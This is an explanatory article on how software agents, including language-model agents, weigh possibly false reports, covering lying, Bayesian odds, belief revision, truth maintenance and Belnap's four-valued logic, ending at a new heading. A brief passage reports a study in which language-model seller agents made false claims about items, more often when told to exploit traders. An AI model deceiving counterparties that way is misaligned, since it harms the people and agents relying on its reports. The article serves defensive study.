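# Trust and reputation mechanisms for agents that may receive false information

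## Agents, reports and the ways a report can be false

Trust and reputation mechanisms are methods a software agent uses to decide which other agents to rely on and how far to believe their reports. A software agent is a program that pursues a goal on its owner's behalf and chooses its own actions. Some agents run on a few hundred lines of hand-written rules, while many newer ones run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In this field, saying that an agent believes something means only that it has stored the thing as true, or as probable to some degree, and acts on it.

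Companies have begun to let such programs spend money. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, describes a November 2026 update to Amazon's marketplace for business software. A company can give an agent a budget and rules about which purchases need a person's approval, and the agent can make the rest on its own. An agent told to build a website might choose an outside vendor's sign-in service, start a trial and pay for a month. It cannot inspect the vendor's data center first, so it has to rely on documents the vendor supplies: a product description, answers to a security questionnaire, and perhaps an outside auditor's assessment.

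Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, trace this dependence to the nature of open systems, which agents can join and leave at any time. The agents have different owners with different aims, and each has limited computing power, storage and bandwidth, so they usually can't get complete information about a partner's abilities and intentions. Agents also learn some facts too late to use them. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), buyer agents see a seller's reputation, price and advertised quality, but discover the true quality only after the purchase.

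Research on the problem developed around the open electronic markets of the late 1990s. Members of electronic communities may never have met and may know nothing of each other's reputation, so Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management through Reputation Mechanisms*, propose mechanisms that draw on members' ratings of one another. Ordinary computer security doesn't solve the problem. Encryption can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but a properly signed message can still be wrong. Even so, the organizers of the 2009 *Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies* at AAMAS, an academic conference on agents, observed that most agent models assumed trustworthy communication.

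### A purchasing agent and its advisors

Suppose a purchasing agent for a small maker of coffee machines needs 2,000 pumps by the end of the month. It finds a supplier that offers them at a good price and promises delivery in ten days. The agent has never dealt with this supplier, so it asks the agents of other firms that have. One replies that the supplier delivers on time, another says that it doesn't, and a third praises every supplier it is asked about.

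The purchasing agent is the *receiver*, which gets reports and must decide how far to believe them. A *source* is anything that supplies a report, such as an agent, a sensor or a document. The other firms' agents are *advisors*, meaning sources that report on the conduct of another agent, and the supplier is the *rated agent* (usually called the "trustee" in research papers). The purchasing agent has no *direct experience* with this supplier. Direct experience is whatever the purchasing agent has observed for itself, such as when its own past orders arrived.

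### How a report goes wrong

Suppose an advisor reports that the supplier delivers late, when in fact it delivers on time. Quite different histories could lie behind that report.

The mildest kind of false report comes from noise, a random slip in observing or transmitting. For example, a scanner on the advisor's loading dock might misread one date in fifty. Noise tends to average out over many reports. Honest error is more persistent because the advisor repeats it. The advisor might confuse two suppliers with similar names, or blame the supplier for delays caused by a courier that the advisor itself picked.

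Two advisors may also agree on every fact and still send opposite reports. If a supplier delivers to both of them two days late, an advisor with a full warehouse may report that the delivery was fine, while one whose assembly line stopped may report that the supplier is unreliable. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that agents judge a partner by their own satisfaction with the outcome, and that a slight delay may count as poor cooperation rather than outright default. Neither advisor is mistaken, but either report can mislead a purchasing agent with a different tolerance for delay.

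A report can also fail to match what the advisor itself believes. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) classifies announcements only by how they relate to the speaker's beliefs. An agent that announces a statement *p* is truthful if it believes *p*, lies if it believes *p* is false, and bluffs if it is uncertain. Suppose an advisor says that a supplier is "always late". The advisor is bluffing if it has never bought from the supplier and says this to seem well informed. It is lying if it believes the opposite and says this because it wants the same scarce pumps for its own firm.

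The traditional definition of a lie, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out, adds an intention: the speaker wants the listener to take the statement as true. Van Ditmarsch leaves intention out. That is convenient for a theory of programs, since what an agent has stored is usually easier to pin down than what it is up to. (With a language model, admittedly, neither is easy.)

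An honest report can be false, as with the advisor that blames the wrong firm for its courier's delays. A lie can also be true, because neither definition requires the statement to be false. The encyclopedia's example is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner believes a comrade is hiding with his cousins but tells the guards he is in the cemetery, to mislead them. The comrade is in fact there, and the guards arrest him.

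A lie can become true because someone told it. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch analyzes, Anne and Bill each have a whole number, 0 or greater, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number. This rules out her having 0, because she would then know that Bill had 1. Bill can't tell whether she has 2 or 4, but he lies and says that he knows her number. Anne believes him. She knows that he has either 1 or 3, and he could know her number only if he had 1, so she sincerely but wrongly announces that she knows his number. She could not have concluded this if she had 4, so Bill learns that she has 2, and his claim to know her number is now true.

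A receiver cannot tell whether an advisor lied just by checking whether its report was true. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 language-model agents each and compared sellers' claims with the market's records of who held each item and its condition. Under ordinary instructions, both sides confirmed completion in 15.4% of the deals that the tested sellers had agreed to even though the seller did not have the item or had overstated its condition. The share rose to 33.4% when the sellers were instructed to exploit other traders. Because the records show only whether a claim was false, these figures do not show how many of the claims were lies, although the increase under hostile instructions is hard to attribute to error.

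A source can also mislead by making only true statements, which philosophers call paltering. Suppose the supplier shipped only one order last month, on the promised day, and writes that every order it shipped that month left on time. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, defines deception as intentionally trying to make another agent believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in pursuit of a further goal. This definition includes paltering. A receiver that only checks whether each sentence is true has no defense against it.

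In a paper for the AAMAS workshop, Robert Demolombe splits trust in a source into parts that help distinguish these cases. A source is *sincere* about *p* if it believes *p* whenever it reports *p*. It is *competent* about *p* if *p* is true whenever it believes *p*. A receiver that is sure of both can conclude from a report of *p* that *p* is true. Lies and bluffs violate sincerity, and honest errors violate competence.

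Real sources have each quality only to a degree, and Demolombe notes that the degrees do not simply multiply. If an advisor believes 90% of its reports, and 80% of those are true, then 72% of its reports are both sincere and true. But some of the 10% it doesn't believe will also be true by luck, like the prisoner's remark about the cemetery. If 30% of those are true, the receiver should expect 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75%, of the advisor's reports to be true.

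### Trust and reputation

*Trust* is one receiver's own estimate of how reliable a particular agent is for a particular purpose. *Reputation* is an estimate of an agent's reliability pooled from the opinions of many agents. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, illustrates the difference by noting that a person can trust someone because of a good reputation or despite a bad one. Trusting someone despite a bad reputation makes sense only if the person knows something others don't, usually from direct experience, and gives it more weight than the reputation. The purchasing agent has no such knowledge of the pump supplier, so for now it must rely on others' opinions.

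Trust depends on the purpose as well as the agent. Suppose Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob always takes his car to a mechanic named Eric. It doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with her child, or even with her car. But if she thinks Bob is a good judge of mechanics, his recommendation gives her some reason to trust Eric with her car, even if Bob can't repair cars himself. Jøsang calls trust in an agent's service *functional trust* and trust in its recommendations *referral trust*.

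The purchasing agent needs to estimate its functional trust in the supplier, and without direct experience it can base that estimate only on its referral trust in the advisors. It should not infer one kind of trust in a firm from the other. A firm that has shipped flawless pumps for a decade deserves high functional trust, but it also has a strong incentive to disparage a rival pump maker when a customer asks about the rival.

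### Weighing one report

How far should a single report move the purchasing agent? Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for taking in evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule,

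odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false.

A supplier counts as reliable if it delivers at least nine orders in ten on time. The purchasing agent gives this supplier a 60% chance of being reliable, based on what it knows of the trade. An advisor then recommends the supplier. This advisor recommends 90% of the reliable suppliers it knows and 30% of the unreliable ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The recommendation raises the odds that the supplier is reliable from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of about 82%.

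Had the advisor called the supplier unreliable, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, and the probability would have dropped to about 18%. The complaint changes the agent's estimate more than the praise does because this advisor praises suppliers rather freely. An advisor that recommends 90% of good and bad suppliers alike has a ratio of 1, so its recommendation should not change the estimate. One that takes money from bad suppliers and recommends them twice as often as good ones has a ratio of one half, so its praise should lower the estimate to about 43%. A receiver can therefore learn even from a dishonest advisor if it knows the direction of the advisor's bias.

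The calculation needs only the two rates, whether they come from noise, error, bluffing or lying. But the cause affects whether the rates will stay the same. A faulty scanner will probably go on misreading one date in fifty, while a liar can change how often it lies as soon as a bigger order comes along. A receiver can use a rating formula to estimate the rates from an advisor's past reports, but the estimate is reliable for new reports only if the advisor goes on behaving as before.

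Each additional report multiplies the odds by its ratio, so a second recommendation with a ratio of 3 would raise the odds from 4.5 to 13.5, a probability of about 93%. This holds only if the two advisors' errors are independent. If the second advisor merely repeats what it heard from the first, its report adds no evidence and the odds should stay at 4.5. Jøsang therefore asks advisors to base their referrals on first-hand experience, not on what others have told them.

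### Two ways to be wrong

At some point the purchasing agent has to turn a probability into a decision to act on the recommendation or set it aside. Its *skepticism strategy* is the rule it uses to decide whether, and how far, to believe a report. Any such rule can lead the receiver to believe a falsehood or reject a truth.

If 60 of 100 suppliers are reliable, an advisor that recommends 90% of reliable suppliers and 30% of unreliable ones makes 54 true recommendations and 12 false ones. A credulous receiver accepts them all. A receiver that believes nothing avoids the 12 false recommendations but loses the 54 true ones. A receiver that waits for a second, independent advisor with the same rates to agree accepts about 49 true recommendations and 4 false ones, so it avoids eight false recommendations but loses five true ones. With the same reports, a stricter rule accepts fewer false recommendations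 only by rejecting more true ones, while better information can reduce both errors.

How strict to be depends on how bad each error would be. Jøsang imagines people at a fire drill who refuse to climb down a frayed old rope from the third floor. In a real fire they would use it, though their opinion of the rope would not have changed. The purchasing agent should order when the odds that the supplier is reliable exceed the loss from a bad supplier divided by the gain from a good one. If loss and gain are equal, one recommendation is ample, since it gives odds of 4.5. If a late delivery would stop the assembly line and cost ten times what the cheap pumps save, the agent needs odds above 10 and should hold the order until a second independent advisor recommends the supplier.

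## Keeping beliefs consistent when a report contradicts them

Suppose the purchasing agent accepts an advisor's recommendation and stores "the supplier delivers on time" as a fact. A week later, another advisor reports the opposite. If the agent had stored a probability, it could lower it. But many programs store plain sentences and draw conclusions from them by rules of logic, so they need a way to handle contradictions.

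### Why one contradiction is dangerous

If the agent stores both sentences, classical logic (the standard logic of mathematics) allows it to prove anything at all. Three lines are enough:

1. The supplier delivers on time. (One advisor said so.)
2. Either the supplier delivers on time or the pumps are free. (This follows from line 1, because an "either–or" sentence is true if one half of it is.)
3. The pumps are free. (The other advisor said that the supplier does not deliver on time, which rules out the first half of line 2.)

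The same steps would prove that the pumps cost a million dollars each. Logicians call this *explosion*.

Once an agent's beliefs contradict each other, the damage is hard to undo. A *belief set* is a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that classical logic has only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence in the language. An agent with conflicting reports about a supplier therefore ends up with the same beliefs as an agent with conflicting reports about the weather, and neither can use those beliefs to work out where it went wrong.

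De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, remarks that few reasoning programs would deduce everything if a contradiction were present, and that conclusions drawn from unaffected data remain useful. But identifying those conclusions takes a lot of work unless the program has recorded how it reached each one.

### A credulous, a skeptical and a revising receiver

Van Ditmarsch compares three skepticism strategies. A *credulous* receiver believes every report, even if its beliefs become inconsistent. A *skeptical* receiver believes a report only if it is consistent with the receiver's existing beliefs. A *revising* receiver also believes every report, but gives up old beliefs to stay consistent. The journal version, *Dynamics of lying* (2014), calls them Cred, Skep and Rev.

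We can represent a receiver's beliefs as a list of states the world might be in. The receiver believes whatever holds in every state on its list. If the only open question is whether a supplier delivers on time, the list has two states, "on time" and "late".

The supplier in fact delivers on time. A rival buyer that wants the pumps for itself lies and says the supplier is late. None of the three receivers has an opinion yet, so the lie contradicts nothing. The credulous and skeptical receivers both remove "on time" from their lists. The revising receiver keeps both states but ranks "late" as more plausible. Because it believes whatever holds in its most plausible states, it now believes the lie, as the other two do.

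Suppose a credulous receiver falsely believes that a supplier delivers late, and an honest advisor then reports that the supplier delivers on time. The receiver rules out "late", the only state it still considered possible. No state remains in which any sentence is false, so the receiver believes every sentence. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues point out in *On the Logic of Lying* that one false belief and one true report are enough to cause this. Later reports can't restore consistency, because a report only removes states.

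The skeptical receiver discards the correction because it conflicts with the receiver's belief. The revising receiver moves "on time" to the top of its ranking and so believes the truth.

That looks like a clear win for revision, but it depends on the order of the reports:

| Order of reports | Credulous | Skeptical | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, then truth | Believes everything | Believes the lie | Believes the truth |
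| Truth, then lie | Believes everything | Believes the truth | Believes the lie |

When reports conflict, the skeptical receiver believes whoever spoke first, and the revising receiver believes whoever spoke last. Neither considers whether the speaker is honest. The revising receiver is a bit like the townspeople in the film *The Invention of Lying*, which van Ditmarsch describes. They believe the hero when he asserts something, when he then asserts its opposite, and when he returns to his original claim.

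The skeptical receiver's mistake can be permanent. Discarding a correction leaves its beliefs about the supplier unchanged, so it will discard the next correction too. Repetition doesn't help in van Ditmarsch's model, because a receiver believes a report completely or not at all. One liar who reports first can therefore outweigh any number of honest advisors. If the receiver also scores advisors by how often they agree with its beliefs, it will mark down the honest ones and give the liar full credit.

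A skeptical receiver can still learn something from a report it rejects. In the riddle where Anne has 2 and Bill has 3, suppose Anne instead opens by falsely claiming to know Bill's number. At that point only someone with 0 could know the other's number, and Bill can see that Anne has 2 or 4, so he doesn't believe her. But if she had 4, she would know that Bill had 3 or 5 and would certainly reject her claim. If she had 2, he might have 1, and then he would have believed her. As van Ditmarsch observes, her attempted lie gives Bill some reason to think she has 2.

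### Deciding what to give up

The revising receiver had only one belief to replace, but a report usually conflicts with several beliefs taken together. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that the supplier has pumps in stock and that the supplier will deliver on time if it has them in stock. If the agent accepts a report that the delivery will be late, it has to give up one of those beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

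The dominant theory of belief revision grew out of a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and takes the name AGM from their initials. It breaks revision into two steps. To revise a belief set *K* by a report *p*, the receiver first removes the opposite of *p*, along with enough other beliefs that the opposite no longer follows. This is *contraction*, written ÷. It then adds *p* and everything that follows, which is *expansion*, written +. In symbols, with ¬*p* for "not *p*",

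*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

The receiver still needs some way to choose what to remove. In a version that Adam Grove proposed in 1988, it ranks the possible states by how close they are to its current beliefs. The purchasing agent might rank them like this, from most to least plausible:

1. The pumps are in stock and will arrive on time.
2. The pumps are in stock and will arrive late.
3. The pumps are out of stock and will arrive late.
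4. The pumps are out of stock and will arrive on time.

At first the agent believes what holds in state 1. If it accepts a report that the delivery will be late, it moves to state 2, the most plausible state in which that is true. It stops expecting the pumps on time but still believes that they are in stock, and will presumably blame the courier. If it instead accepts a report that the pumps are out of stock, it moves to state 3 and gives up both beliefs. Both changes are minimal, meaning that the agent moves only as far down the ranking as it must to accept the report.

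AGM revision has to meet six basic conditions, which the field calls postulates:

- *Closure*: the new belief set includes everything that follows from it.
- *Success*: the new belief set includes the report.
- *Inclusion*: the receiver adopts nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs together with the report.
- *Vacuity*: if the report doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the receiver adds it and gives up nothing.
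- *Consistency*: the new belief set is consistent, unless the report contradicts itself.
- *Extensionality*: two reports that are logically equivalent have the same effect.

The AGM postulates allow a receiver to discard beliefs that have nothing to do with the report it is accepting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a receiver that satisfies the postulates but, whenever a report contradicts any of its beliefs, discards all its old beliefs and keeps only the report and its consequences. A rival could make this receiver forget every price and courier schedule it knew by sending one false delivery date. Later researchers added conditions that confine a revision to beliefs related to the report, and showed that these are compatible with the AGM postulates. An agent that receives reports from strangers should satisfy these added conditions too.

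#### Must the receiver accept every report?

Success is the most controversial of the six postulates. The usual objection is that an agent may reasonably find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them. The objection is stronger when reports may be false, because under Success any source can make the receiver believe anything that isn't self-contradictory just by saying it.

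Several variants of belief revision drop the postulate that the receiver must accept every new report. In *screened revision*, which Makinson proposed in 1997, the receiver has core beliefs that no report can overturn. A purchasing agent might treat its spending limit as a core belief and reject a message saying that its owner has doubled the limit. In *credibility-limited revision*, the receiver accepts only reports that belong to a set it considers credible. In *selective revision*, it can accept part of a report. If an advisor writes that a supplier delivers late and is about to go bankrupt, the agent could accept the claim about deliveries but not the one about bankruptcy.

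With these variants, someone still has to decide which beliefs are core and which reports are credible, perhaps based on each source's expertise. No correction can remove a badly chosen core belief, so the skeptical receiver's problem returns.

#### Revising more than once

The basic postulates cover a single revision, but an agent in a market receives reports repeatedly. Darwiche and Pearl proposed four further conditions for repeated revision in 1997. One of them applies directly to lies and corrections. If a second report contradicts the first, the receiver should end up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only the second. In symbols, if *q* implies ¬*p*, then (*K* \* *p*) \* *q* = *K* \* *q*.

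When a receiver corrects a first report that was a lie, it also removes whatever it had concluded from that report. This does equal harm if the first report was true and the second was the lie, because the receiver then discards conclusions it drew from a true report. Researchers still disagree widely about how a receiver should reorder its states after each report.

Siding with the latest report makes more sense when the world may have changed. A supplier that delivered late in March may deliver on time in June, in which case the two advisors don't disagree. Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested in 1992 that a program attach a time to each sentence, so that "late in March" and "on time in June" can both stay in the database. It seems sensible to check whether the reports describe different times before giving up any belief.

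### Keeping track of what each belief rests on

So far the correction has always been a report that contradicts the lie. Often the receiver learns something about the source instead, for example that an advisor takes money from the supplier. The receiver can then no longer rely on the advisor's reports, though they may still be true.

AGM handles this case badly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with an example. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source says that she did have a child. The reader should now believe only that. But AGM contraction obeys a further postulate, *Recovery*, under which adding back a removed belief restores every belief that was removed with it. The reader therefore believes again in both the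 son and the daughter, even though the only source for them was a novel. This happens because the contraction leaves in place conditionals such as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from the original belief that she had a son.

One remedy is to store only a *belief base*, the beliefs that the receiver holds independently of others, and to derive the rest when needed. Two agents can then hold all the same beliefs but revise them differently after the same news. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now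 expects her not to.

*Truth maintenance systems*, which Jon Doyle helped to pioneer in 1979, keep fuller records. Such a system runs alongside a reasoning program and stores the sentences from which the program drew each conclusion. Despite its name, it cannot check whether sentences are true. In Doyle's kind of system, the program holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer's version labels each belief with every set of underlying assumptions that would be enough to support it.

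De Kleer had used this approach to find faults in electronic circuits. The program assumed that each component worked and predicted what a measurement should show. If a prediction turned out wrong, at least one of the components it depended on had to be faulty. The same reasoning works for sources, with "this advisor's reports are true" in place of "this component works".

#### Five beliefs from two sources

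Suppose the purchasing agent has heard from two firms, Alder and Birch. Let A be the assumption that Alder's reports are true, and B the assumption that Birch's are. The agent has five beliefs:

| Belief | Where it came from | Enough to support it | If the agent drops A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The supplier has 2,000 pumps in stock | Alder | A | Goes |
| 2. Its courier takes three days | Birch | B | Stays |
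| 3. The pumps will arrive this month | Beliefs 1 and 2 | A and B together | Goes |
| 4. The supplier is solvent | Alder and, separately, Birch | A alone or B alone | Stays |
| 5. A deposit would be safe | Belief 4 | A alone or B alone | Stays |

Now the agent finds out that Alder has been taking money from the supplier, and drops assumption A. It also drops beliefs 1 and 3, because each needs A. It keeps belief 2, which never depended on Alder, and beliefs 4 and 5, which lose one support but are still supported by Birch's report.

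The agent stops believing that the pumps are in the warehouse, but it doesn't conclude that the warehouse is empty. De Kleer stresses that not believing something differs from believing the opposite. If an investigation later clears Alder, the agent can restore A, and beliefs 1 and 3 return without any new reasoning. Keeping such records can save a lot of computation. In one of de Kleer's small search problems, ordinary backtracking needed 14 demanding calculations, and saving earlier results would have made eight of them unnecessary.

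The labels also help when no source has been exposed. Suppose the agent still accepts both assumptions when Birch reports that the supplier's warehouse is empty. This contradicts belief 1, so A and B can't both be true. The system records the pair as a *nogood*, de Kleer's term for a set of assumptions that contradict one another. Belief 3 needs both assumptions, so it no longer has any support. Belief 1 still holds if Alder is right, belief 2 holds if Birch is right, and beliefs 4 and 5 hold if either of them is. The database is inconsistent, but the agent can't use the contradiction to prove arbitrary claims, because the system never accepts a conclusion that rests on a nogood.

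This method depends on accurate records of what each belief rests on. If Birch had repeated what Alder told it about the supplier's finances, belief 4 would rest on Alder alone, and the agent should have dropped beliefs 4 and 5 as well. Using one assumption per firm is also crude, since a firm may know the supplier's stock well and its finances badly. The agent could use a separate assumption for each subject or each report, but the bookkeeping grows quickly. Even 20 assumptions have more than a million possible combinations, although the system only needs to store the smallest sets that support each belief. The agent also can't determine from a nogood whether Alder or Birch is wrong, only that at least one of them is.

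### Reasoning with the contradiction left in

Nuel Belnap took a different approach in two 1977 papers, one of them titled *How a Computer Should Think*. Belnap imagined a computer that answers questions using information from several sources, which may contradict one another or provide no answer, and changed the logic so that the computer would not have to choose between them.

The computer marks each basic sentence "told true" if any source says it is true, and "told false" if any source says it is false. A sentence can have either mark, both, or neither, which gives the four values that Omori and Wansing (2019), in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic*, describe as told only true, told only false, told both, and told neither. These values describe what the sources have said, so "told both" means that the sources disagree about the supplier, not that the supplier itself has contradictory properties.

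Simple rules extend the marks to longer sentences. "Not *p*" counts as told true if *p* is told false, and as told false if *p* is told true. "*p* or *q*" is told true if at least one half is told true, and told false if both halves are told false. "*p* and *q*" is told true if both halves are told true, and told false if at least one half is told false.

In the three-line proof that the pumps are free, "the supplier delivers on time" is marked both told true and told false. Line 2, "either the supplier delivers on time or the pumps are free", is told true because its first half is. The denial, "the supplier does not deliver on time", is also told true. But if "the pumps are free" is told only false, then line 3, the proof's conclusion, is not told true. Belnap's logic doesn't allow the step to line 3 because it can lead from sentences that are told true to one that isn't. A sentence can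 be told true and told false at once, so denying the first half of line 2 doesn't stop that half from making line 2 told true.

The drawback is that Belnap's logic forbids a step people use all the time. If one advisor says that a shipment is at the port or in the warehouse, and another says that it isn't at the port, anyone would conclude that it's in the warehouse. Belnap's logic doesn't permit that conclusion, even though the two reports don't contradict each other.

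The order of the reports no longer matters, because the computer ends up with "both" whether the lie or the truth comes first. But the four values don't record who said what or how many said it. Even if a hundred honest advisors have confirmed a sentence, a single liar can change its value from "told only true" to "both". A liar could then easily keep an agent from acting if the agent won't pay a deposit on disputed information.

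More values are needed when such computers report to one another. One might list a sentence as told only true, while another lists it as told both true and false. A computer that collects these reports must record which combination of Belnap's four values it has received. There are 2⁴ such combinations, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* concludes that the collecting computer's logic needs 16 values.

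Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a version of Belnap's computer with a language model as its source. The program separately prompts the model to verify a statement and to refute it. If the model does both, it has contradicted itself, and if it can do neither, it has too little information. It could do neither for a statement dating the discovery of America to 1492, because it could not settle how to count indigenous peoples and the Norse.

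On statements from two factual benchmarks, asking the two questions instead of one raised macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights each class of answer equally, by about 6 percentage points. The program abstains when the model contradicts itself or is uncertain, so part of the gain may come from skipping hard cases.

Allen and colleagues also tried the method on a medication-safety database with 228 stated facts and 712 inferred ones. It found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors, such as inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The rest of the database remained usable. This seems to me the best argument for leaving contradictions in place, because a pharmacist can check a list of 92, and a program that revised its beliefs each time without recording the change would have left no list to check.

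### What each method keeps and loses

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous acceptance | Every report | All useful distinctions, after one contradiction |
| Skeptical rejection | Consistency and all earlier beliefs | True reports that contradict an earlier falsehood |
| AGM revision | Consistency and the latest report | True beliefs that a later lie contradicts, and the record of who said what |
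| Truth maintenance | The grounds for each belief, and conclusions that don't depend on a discredited source | Computing time and storage |
| Belnap's logic | Both sides of every disagreement | A common form of inference, and the number and identity of the sources |

The agent's task determines which losses matter. A database that many buyers consult can answer "both" and let each buyer decide. The purchasing agent has to order the pumps or not, so it eventually needs a single answer, and revision provides one. Truth maintenance is most useful when the agent expects to find out later that some of its sources were dishonest, provided it has recorded the sources from the start. An agent could also combine the methods, for example by storing the grounds for each belief, leaving a conflict unresolved while nothing depends on it, and revising only when it has to act.

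The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that belief revision theory deals with consistency rather than truth. If one agent reports that a warehouse is full and another reports that it is empty, a purchasing agent can believe either report without contradicting itself. To choose well, it needs to know which of the two agents could have seen the shelves.

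## Believing a source only on what it is competent to judge

An advisor that has visited the supplier's warehouse can say whether there are pumps on the shelves, but it may know nothing about the supplier's finances. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, build this limited trust into belief revision. Their receiver weakens each report to what the source is competent to judge, then revises its beliefs with the weakened report.

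### The doctor and the diamond

A patient wearing a necklace with a jewel sees a doctor about trouble breathing. The doctor says that the patient has a throat infection and that the jewel isn't a diamond. The patient should presumably believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel.

There are four possible states, since the patient may be sick or well and the jewel may be a diamond or a fake. The patient sorts them into non-overlapping groups, called *cells*, which together form a *partition*. Two states go into different cells if the patient trusts the doctor to tell them apart, and into the same cell if not. The doctor's partition has one cell for the two sick states and another for the two well states. A jeweler's would have one cell for the two diamond states and another for the two fake ones.

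When a report *p* arrives, the patient takes three steps:

1. List the states in which *p* is true.
2. Widen the list by adding every state that shares a cell with one already on it. Booth and Hunter write the widened list as Π[*p*], where Π is the partition.
3. Believe whatever holds in the most plausible states on the widened list.

Ordinary revision skips the second step. Suppose the patient starts out believing "well, diamond". The next most plausible states are "sick, diamond" and "well, fake", which are tied, and the least plausible is "sick, fake". The doctor might make any of three reports:

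| Doctor's report | True in | Widened to | Patient then believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are sick" | Both sick states | The same two states | Sick, diamond |
| "The jewel is a fake" | Both fake states | All four states | Well, diamond (no change) |
| "You are sick and the jewel is a fake" | "Sick, fake" only | Both sick states | Sick, diamond |

In the last row, the doctor says "sick, fake", but the patient accepts only "sick". The patient doesn't trust the doctor to tell that state from "sick, diamond", and so concludes "sick, diamond", which is more plausible. If the jeweler had said the same sentence, the patient would have concluded "well, fake".

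*Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014), an earlier version of the theory, also lets the two experts report together. The patient widens each report separately and keeps only the states that appear in both widened reports. If the doctor says "sick" and the jeweler says "fake", the patient believes both claims. If the doctor says "fake" and the jeweler says "sick", the patient believes neither.

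At one extreme, the patient puts all four states in a single cell, so every report widens to the full list and the patient's beliefs never change. At the other extreme, each state has its own cell, so widening adds nothing and the patient believes whatever the source says, as in ordinary revision.

The purchasing agent can use the same method. It ranked "in stock and late" as more plausible than "out of stock and late". Suppose a courier's agent reports that the pumps are out of stock and will arrive late. Ordinary revision would accept both claims. If the purchasing agent trusts the courier only about arrival times, it widens the report to include both late states, picks the more plausible one, and continues to believe the pumps are in stock.

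Competence doesn't always follow topics, so a list of trusted topics can't always replace a partition, though it would be simpler and would work just as well in the examples so far. Hunter gives the example of a doctor who knows about lung infections in factory workers but not in the crew of a space shuttle. A source might also know that at least one of two things is true without knowing which.

#### Accepting part of a report

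Trust-sensitive revision is a special case of selective revision, which Eduardo Fermé and Sven Ove Hansson introduced in 1999. In selective revision, a function *f* turns each report *p* into a version the receiver can accept, and the receiver revises by *f*(*p*) instead of *p*. Booth and Hunter derive *f* from what the receiver thinks the source can tell apart.

Credibility-limited revision, studied in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), is cruder because the patient would have to accept or reject the doctor's whole sentence. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) calls this all-or-nothing treatment inadequate for reports with several parts. It extends partial acceptance to belief update, where the receiver tracks a changing world.

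In Fermé and Hansson's model, the receiver still fully accepts any report that is consistent with its beliefs. Booth and Hunter drop this rule. They see no reason to believe an untrusted source just because nothing has contradicted it yet. Van Ditmarsch's skeptical receiver kept believing a lie because it had accepted the first report it heard. A trust-sensitive receiver can ignore even a first report if it already considers the source incompetent on the subject.

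### The Dead Battery Problem

Booth and Hunter offer a counterexample to the idea that a receiver who would believe a source that says a battery is dead should also believe it when it says the battery works. The idea seems plausible because the source either can judge the battery or can't.

A lamp takes two batteries. It is bright if both work, dim if only one does, and dark if neither does. The receiver supplies one battery and an adversary supplies the other. The receiver believes its own battery works and has no opinion about the adversary's. The adversary then tests the lamp in private.

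The adversary can tell whether the lamp is bright, dim or dark, but a dim lamp looks the same whichever battery is dead. The receiver therefore uses three cells: "both work", "only one works" (which contains two states) and "neither works".

Suppose the adversary reports, "My battery works." That is true if both batteries work or if only the adversary's does. The state "only the adversary's works" shares a cell with "only the receiver's works", so the receiver adds the latter to the list. The receiver still believes its own battery works, and two states on the list fit that belief. The adversary's battery works in one and not in the other, so the receiver has learned nothing from the report.

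Suppose the adversary reports, "My battery is dead." The widened list contains every state except "both work". Only one of those states has the receiver's battery working, and in that state the adversary's is dead, so the receiver believes the report.

This asymmetry makes sense because an adversary that assumed its own battery worked might see a dim light, blame the receiver's battery, and sincerely report that its own battery works. Booth and Hunter add that such an adversary would call its own battery dead only if the lamp stayed dark.

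But their story supports a stronger conclusion than their method reaches. If the lamp stayed dark, the receiver's battery is dead too, yet the receiver still believes it works. The partition represents only what the adversary can see and leaves out what it believed before looking. A receiver that knew about those earlier beliefs should draw the stronger conclusion.

### Getting a claim believed by reporting something else

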